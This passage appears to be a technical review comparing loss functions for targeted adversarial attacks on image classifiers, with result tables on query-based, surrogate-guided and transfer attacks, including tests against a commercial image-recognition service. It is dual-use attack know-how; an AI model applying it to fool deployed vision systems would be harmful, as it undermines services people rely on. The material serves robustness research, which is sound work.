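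Suppose the target for the cat photograph is fox, and a change to one square lowers the cat logit from 4 to 3.8 but raises the dog logit from 3 to 3.7. The targeted margin falls from 3 to 2.8, so the search keeps the change, although dog is now much further ahead of fox. Cross-entropy with fox as the label rises from 3.36 to 3.49, so a search using that loss would reject the change.

Switching is less of a problem in an untargeted attack, where only one incorrect label has to overtake the correct one, than in a targeted attack on ImageNet, where the target has to overtake all 999 other labels. Lin and colleagues saw leading labels alternate in targeted attacks with gradients, which makes the hypothesis more plausible. But Andriushchenko and colleagues gave no query counts for the targeted margin when they explained their change to cross-entropy, so it is unclear how much the change helped.

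They tested the cross-entropy version on Inception-v3 with a random target for each image. The table compares it with the closest competitors.

| Limit | Attack | Failure rate | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | Square Attack | 0.0% | 4,584 | 2,859 |
| L-infinity | Evolutionary search (CMA) | 0.0% | 6,662 | 4,692 |
| L2 | Square Attack | 33.5% | 19,794 | 15,946 |
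| L2 | Bandits | 24.5% | 20,489 | 17,122 |
| L2 | SimBA-DCT | 25.5% | 30,576 | 30,180 |

The L-infinity test used 1,000 images with up to 100,000 queries each, and the L2 test used 200 images with up to 60,000 queries each. Square Attack was clearly the best of the attacks tested under the L-infinity limit, but failed more often than both competitors under the L2 limit. Both tests compared whole attacks, so they can't show which loss is better for a targeted search.

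### Comparing the target with one fixed label

Willmott, Sahu and colleagues (2021), in *You Only Query Once*, made nearly the opposite choice. They used cross-entropy with the correct label for untargeted attacks. For targeted ones, they raised the same difference between logits as MultiTargeted:

L = z_t − z_y

Because y stays fixed, the target is always compared with the same label, but the loss ignores all labels except y and the target. In the example above, the change would count as progress even if it raised the dog logit to 5. If the attacker doesn't know the correct label, Willmott and colleagues replace it with the highest-scoring label other than the target, so the comparison can again switch between labels.

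Their attack looks for a single perturbation that works on any image, and it queries the model only once or twice per image. On ResNet-50, it imposed the target label on more than 20% of images with one query per image and more than 66% with two. Since the images have different correct labels, the search averages over many competing labels, which may make a fixed comparison less risky than for a single photograph.

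### Queries guided by another network

An attacker with a network similar to the victim, called the source, can use the source's gradients to choose what to submit to the victim. In *Attacking Deep Networks with Surrogate-Based Adversarial Black-Box Methods Is Easy*, Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto (2022) define the loss as the runner-up's score minus the top label's, or the target's score minus the top label's in a targeted attack. They rank the labels by the victim's scores, since the source may rank them differently, but compute the gradient on the source. The attack tries a step in each direction along this gradient and keeps one that raises the loss on the victim.

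If no source model provides a useful step, the attack gives every label a random weight between −1 and 1 and follows the gradient of the weighted sum of scores. In untargeted tests with ResNet-152 as the only source, the attack fooled VGG-16 on 99.90% of images, with a median of 6 queries. Without the random weights, it succeeded on only 58.55%. On Inception-v3, removing them reduced success from 98.60% to 38.25%. The margin's gradient on one network is evidently a good first guess for another, but many images need the gradient of a different weighted sum of scores.

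In *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022), Cai, Song and colleagues ran PGD on up to 20 source models at once and used the victim's scores to adjust each model's weight. In a targeted test with 100 images and VGG-19 as the victim, cross-entropy and the Carlini-Wagner loss performed similarly. They chose the Carlini-Wagner loss because its sign shows whether the attack has succeeded. They ran only about ten PGD steps per query, which may be too few for the losses to differ much.

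### When the source model is already certain

An attacker who relies on transfer alone has a reason to continue after the source model outputs the target label, because a larger lead for the target's logit on the source makes the image more likely to fool the victim, as with Carlini and Wagner's κ. But the gradient of targeted cross-entropy gives that logit a weight of 1 − p_t, which becomes small just as this stage begins. With two labels, the weight is only 0.0025 at a lead of 6 and about 2 × 10^−9 at a lead of 20.

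Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Logit Margin Matters*, tracked 50 images through a targeted attack on ResNet-50. With cross-entropy loss, the target logit's lead grew quickly in the first few iterations, then levelled off at around 10. Further iterations lowered the top logits together without increasing the lead.

Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, therefore dropped the softmax and minimised

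L_logit = −z_t

The weight on the target's logit is now constant. This loss rewards even a change that raises the fox and cat logits equally. That flaw matters less if, as Weng and colleagues assume, the final layer's weights for all the labels add up to nearly zero. The average logit then hardly moves, so raising the fox logit also raises fox's lead over the average label. Some other logits can still rise, and Weng and colleagues saw this in long runs.

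Zhao and colleagues tested the loss on 1,000 ImageNet-like images with a budget of 16 levels. They used sign steps with momentum, smoothed gradients, and random resizing and padding, which help prevent the perturbation from overfitting to the source model. The table gives the share of images that the victim assigned to the target label when ResNet-50 was the source model.

| Loss | Iterations | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 |
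|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 20 | 26.9% | 17.3% |
| Po+Trip | 20 | 26.7% | 18.8% |
| Logit | 20 | 29.3% | 24.0% |
| Cross-entropy | 300 | 42.6% | 30.4% |
| Po+Trip | 300 | 54.7% | 34.4% |
| Logit | 300 | 72.5% | 62.7% |

Earlier studies usually stopped after 20 iterations or fewer, when the three losses were still close on DenseNet-121. After 300 iterations, the logit loss was about 30 points ahead of cross-entropy on both victim models. Zhao and colleagues also found that the Carlini-Wagner loss transferred consistently worse than the logit loss.

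The source model mattered as much as the loss. With DenseNet-121 as the victim and 300 iterations, the logit loss succeeded on 13.2% of images crafted on VGG-16 and 5.3% of those crafted on Inception-v3. Cross-entropy succeeded on 0.1% and 2.9%, respectively.

### Po+Trip

Li, Deng and colleagues had proposed Po+Trip in 2020 to counter the fading gradient. As Zhao and colleagues describe it, the first part is a Poincaré distance, a measure from hyperbolic geometry that grows without limit towards the edge of a unit ball:

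L_Po = arccosh(1 + 2|u − v|² / ((1 − |u|²)(1 − |v|²)))

Here u is the vector of logits divided by a norm, and v has 1 − 10^−5 for the target label and 0 for the others. The formula requires |u| to be below 1, so the norm can't be the Euclidean length, which would make |u| exactly 1. Dividing by the sum of the absolute logits works in practice.

The second part is a triplet loss, which pulls the image towards the target and pushes it away from the correct label:

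L_Trip = max(D_t − D_y + γ, 0), where D_i = 1 − |z_i| / |z|

D_i is a distance based on the angle between the logits and label i, and γ is the margin by which the target's distance must be smaller than the true label's before the triplet term becomes zero. For the cat photograph with fox as the target, D is 0.80 for fox and 0.22 for cat, so the triplet term is 0.59 + γ. The full loss is L_Po + λ · L_Trip, where λ sets the weight of the triplet term.

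Po+Trip's advantage over cross-entropy depended on how many iterations the attack ran. Zhao and colleagues ran attacks on groups of source models that included some similar to the victim. After 20 iterations, Po+Trip succeeded on 56.8% of images and cross-entropy on 51.6%. After 100 iterations, the rates were 84.4% for Po+Trip, 87.7% for cross-entropy and 88.1% for the logit loss.

### Rescaling cross-entropy for transfer

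Weng and colleagues kept cross-entropy and made it saturate later. Their first method divides all the logits by a constant temperature T. Their second divides them by the gap between the two highest logits, which is the same rescaling as in MIFPE, but with a target label. The third replaces cross-entropy with a loss based on an angle:

L_angle = −(W_t · φ) / (|W_t| |φ|)

φ is the list of features that enters the final layer, and W_t is that layer's list of weights for the target. The loss falls as φ turns towards W_t, whatever its length.

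They repeated Zhao and colleagues' set-up with 300 iterations and averaged five runs.

| Loss | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 to VGG-16 | VGG-16 to DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 42.7% | 29.1% | 0.3% |
| Po+Trip | 54.8% | 34.7% | 0.5% |
| Logit | 71.8% | 62.4% | 13.9% |
| Cross-entropy, T = 5 | 77.8% | 66.1% | 7.8% |
| Cross-entropy, divided by the gap | 76.5% | 65.7% | 14.5% |
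| Angle | 77.2% | 65.2% | 0.5% |
| T = 5 combined with angle | 82.4% | 72.2% | 2.3% |

All three methods improved on the logit loss when ResNet-50 was the source, and combining two of them helped further. With VGG-16 as the source, only division by the gap beat the logit loss, by 0.6 points, and the angle loss failed almost completely. Division by the gap is a good choice for an attacker who doesn't have time to tune T for each source.

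Temperature also helped when Weng and colleagues trained a network to generate the perturbations. Setting T to 5 raised average success on five ImageNet networks, including the source, from 80.2% to 92.0%. It helped less in an attack that already projected the image onto varied 3D objects. With ResNet-50 as the source, average success over nine victims was 53.4% with the logit loss, 55.5% with T = 5 and 57.2% with division by the gap.

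### Is the small gradient to blame?

Zhao et al. and Weng et al. attribute cross-entropy's poor transfer to its vanishing gradient. This explanation is incomplete, because a sign step has the same length however small the gradient is. Zhao et al.'s momentum formula also divides each gradient by its total size before adding it to the momentum. The shrinkage would matter if a program skipped this division, because the large early gradients would then dominate the momentum. Zhao et al.'s explanation for Po+Trip, that its growing gradients make the steps too large, has the same problem.

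Temperature also changes how cross-entropy divides its downward push among the other labels. Suppose an attack on the cat photograph has already made fox the top label, while the logits for cat, dog and truck are still 4, 3 and 0. The table gives each label's share of the push, alongside Weng and colleagues' success rates for attacks transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121.

| T | cat | dog | truck | Transfer success |
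|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88% | 12% | 0% | 19.5% |
| 1 | 72% | 27% | 1% | 42.7% |
| 2 | 57% | 35% | 8% | 67.7% |
| 5 | 44% | 36% | 20% | 77.8% |
| 20 | 36% | 34% | 30% | 74.3% |
| 100 | 34% | 34% | 33% | 72.3% |

At low temperatures, the attack concentrates on the source model's strongest competing labels, which may not be the strongest competitors on the victim model. At very high temperatures, it pushes all the other labels down almost equally. Weng and colleagues show that the gradient then points in nearly the same direction as the logit loss's, and the similar success rates, 72.3% and 71.8%, are consistent with this. Moderate temperatures, which still put some extra pressure on the strongest competitors, gave the best results. This difference in how the pressure is spread across labels would explain the results even where gradient size has no effect, but no experiment here separates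 its effect from that of gradient size.

### Low-ranked targets

The ranking of the losses can depend on the target label. Zhao and colleagues varied the target's original rank among the 1,000 labels, and Weng and colleagues repeated the test with ResNet-50 as the source and DenseNet-121 as the victim.

| Test | Loss | Ranked 2nd | Ranked 200th | Ranked 1,000th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Cross-entropy | 89.9% | 49.7% | 25.1% |
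| Zhao and colleagues | Po+Trip | 82.6% | 58.4% | 38.2% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Logit | 83.8% | 75.0% | 52.8% |
| Weng and colleagues | Cross-entropy | 77.4% | 26.9% | 7.0% |
| Weng and colleagues | Logit | 83.7% | 74.5% | 52.4% |
| Weng and colleagues | Cross-entropy, T = 5 | 91.3% | 77.1% | 58.8% |
| Weng and colleagues | Cross-entropy, divided by the gap | 87.4% | 61.3% | 23.0% |
| Weng and colleagues | Angle | 92.4% | 80.3% | 66.3% |

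In the first test, plain cross-entropy was the best loss when the target was the runner-up label and the worst when it was the lowest-ranked label. In the second test, it was not the best for the runner-up. The two papers report similar results for the logit loss, but their cross-entropy results differ by 12 to 23 points for no obvious reason, so it is uncertain whether cross-entropy has an advantage with easy targets.

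Dividing the logits by the gap between the top two worked badly for low-ranked targets. At the start of such an attack, the two highest logits both belong to other labels. If they are nearly equal, the division makes the logits very large, and cross-entropy lowers few logits much besides those two and any close behind them. This may be why a constant temperature did better.

Both groups also tested images from four source models on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-recognition service. Zhao and colleagues got the target label for 18 of 100 images with the logit loss, 8 with Po+Trip and 7 with cross-entropy. In Weng and colleagues' test, the logit loss succeeded on 16, T = 5 on 15 and division by the gap on 12. The improvement from rescaling did not carry over to this service, although 100 images are too few to detect a small difference.

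### Newer architectures

Most of these results come from convolutional networks designed between 2014 and 2016. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) also includes vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compare them with one another. Its targeted attacks on ResNet-50 ran for 300 iterations with a budget of 16/255. The last row shows an attack that mixes the source model's internal features with those of clean images.

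| Attack | ResNet-50 (source) | VGG-16 | ViT | PiT | Visformer | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Po+Trip | 100.0% | 5.0% | 0.8% | 5.2% | 13.9% | 5.0% |
| Logit | 57.2% | 22.8% | 2.4% | 5.5% | 24.7% | 10.5% |
| Logit calibration | 56.5% | 21.9% | 1.6% | 6.0% | 24.3% | 8.8% |
| Feature mixing | 99.1% | 54.2% | 21.6% | 38.1% | 63.7% | 46.0% |

The average success rate over all seven undefended victims, including two that the table omits, was 6.4% for Po+Trip, 14.6% for the logit loss and 14.4% for calibration. The logit loss kept its lead over Po+Trip, but the improvement Weng and colleagues reported from calibration disappeared. Wang and colleagues write that Po+Trip improves on standard logit-based losses, but their own figures contradict this for all seven victims. Their comparison has no row for plain cross-entropy, so it can't confirm the largest gain Zhao and colleagues reported.

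Po+Trip always succeeded on the source model but rarely on the victims, so success on the source predicts transfer poorly. Feature mixing averaged 47.6% on the seven victims and improved transfer much more than any change of loss in the benchmark.

Other studies also found low success against transformers. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) reported average success rates of 0.6% to 2.8% for the logit loss on ViT, PiT and Visformer, depending on the source model. Attacking many regions of the image at once raised this range to 1.0% to 7.7%. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) reported an average of 10.3% for a margin-based loss against four transformers, with DenseNet-121 as the source model. Fine-tuning the adversarial images raised this to 15.6%.

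The logit loss can be difficult to combine with a goal for the internal features. *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022) adds a term that rewards similar features in the whole image and a cropped part of it. The term helped less with the logit loss. That loss can improve without limit, while the similarity has a fixed maximum, so the attack can keep raising the target's logit instead of making the features more similar.

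None of the four attacks in Wang and colleagues' table succeeded on more than 0.2% of images against an adversarially trained network. White-box attacks cause many such networks to misclassify a large share of images, so resisting a targeted transfer attack is very weak evidence of robustness.
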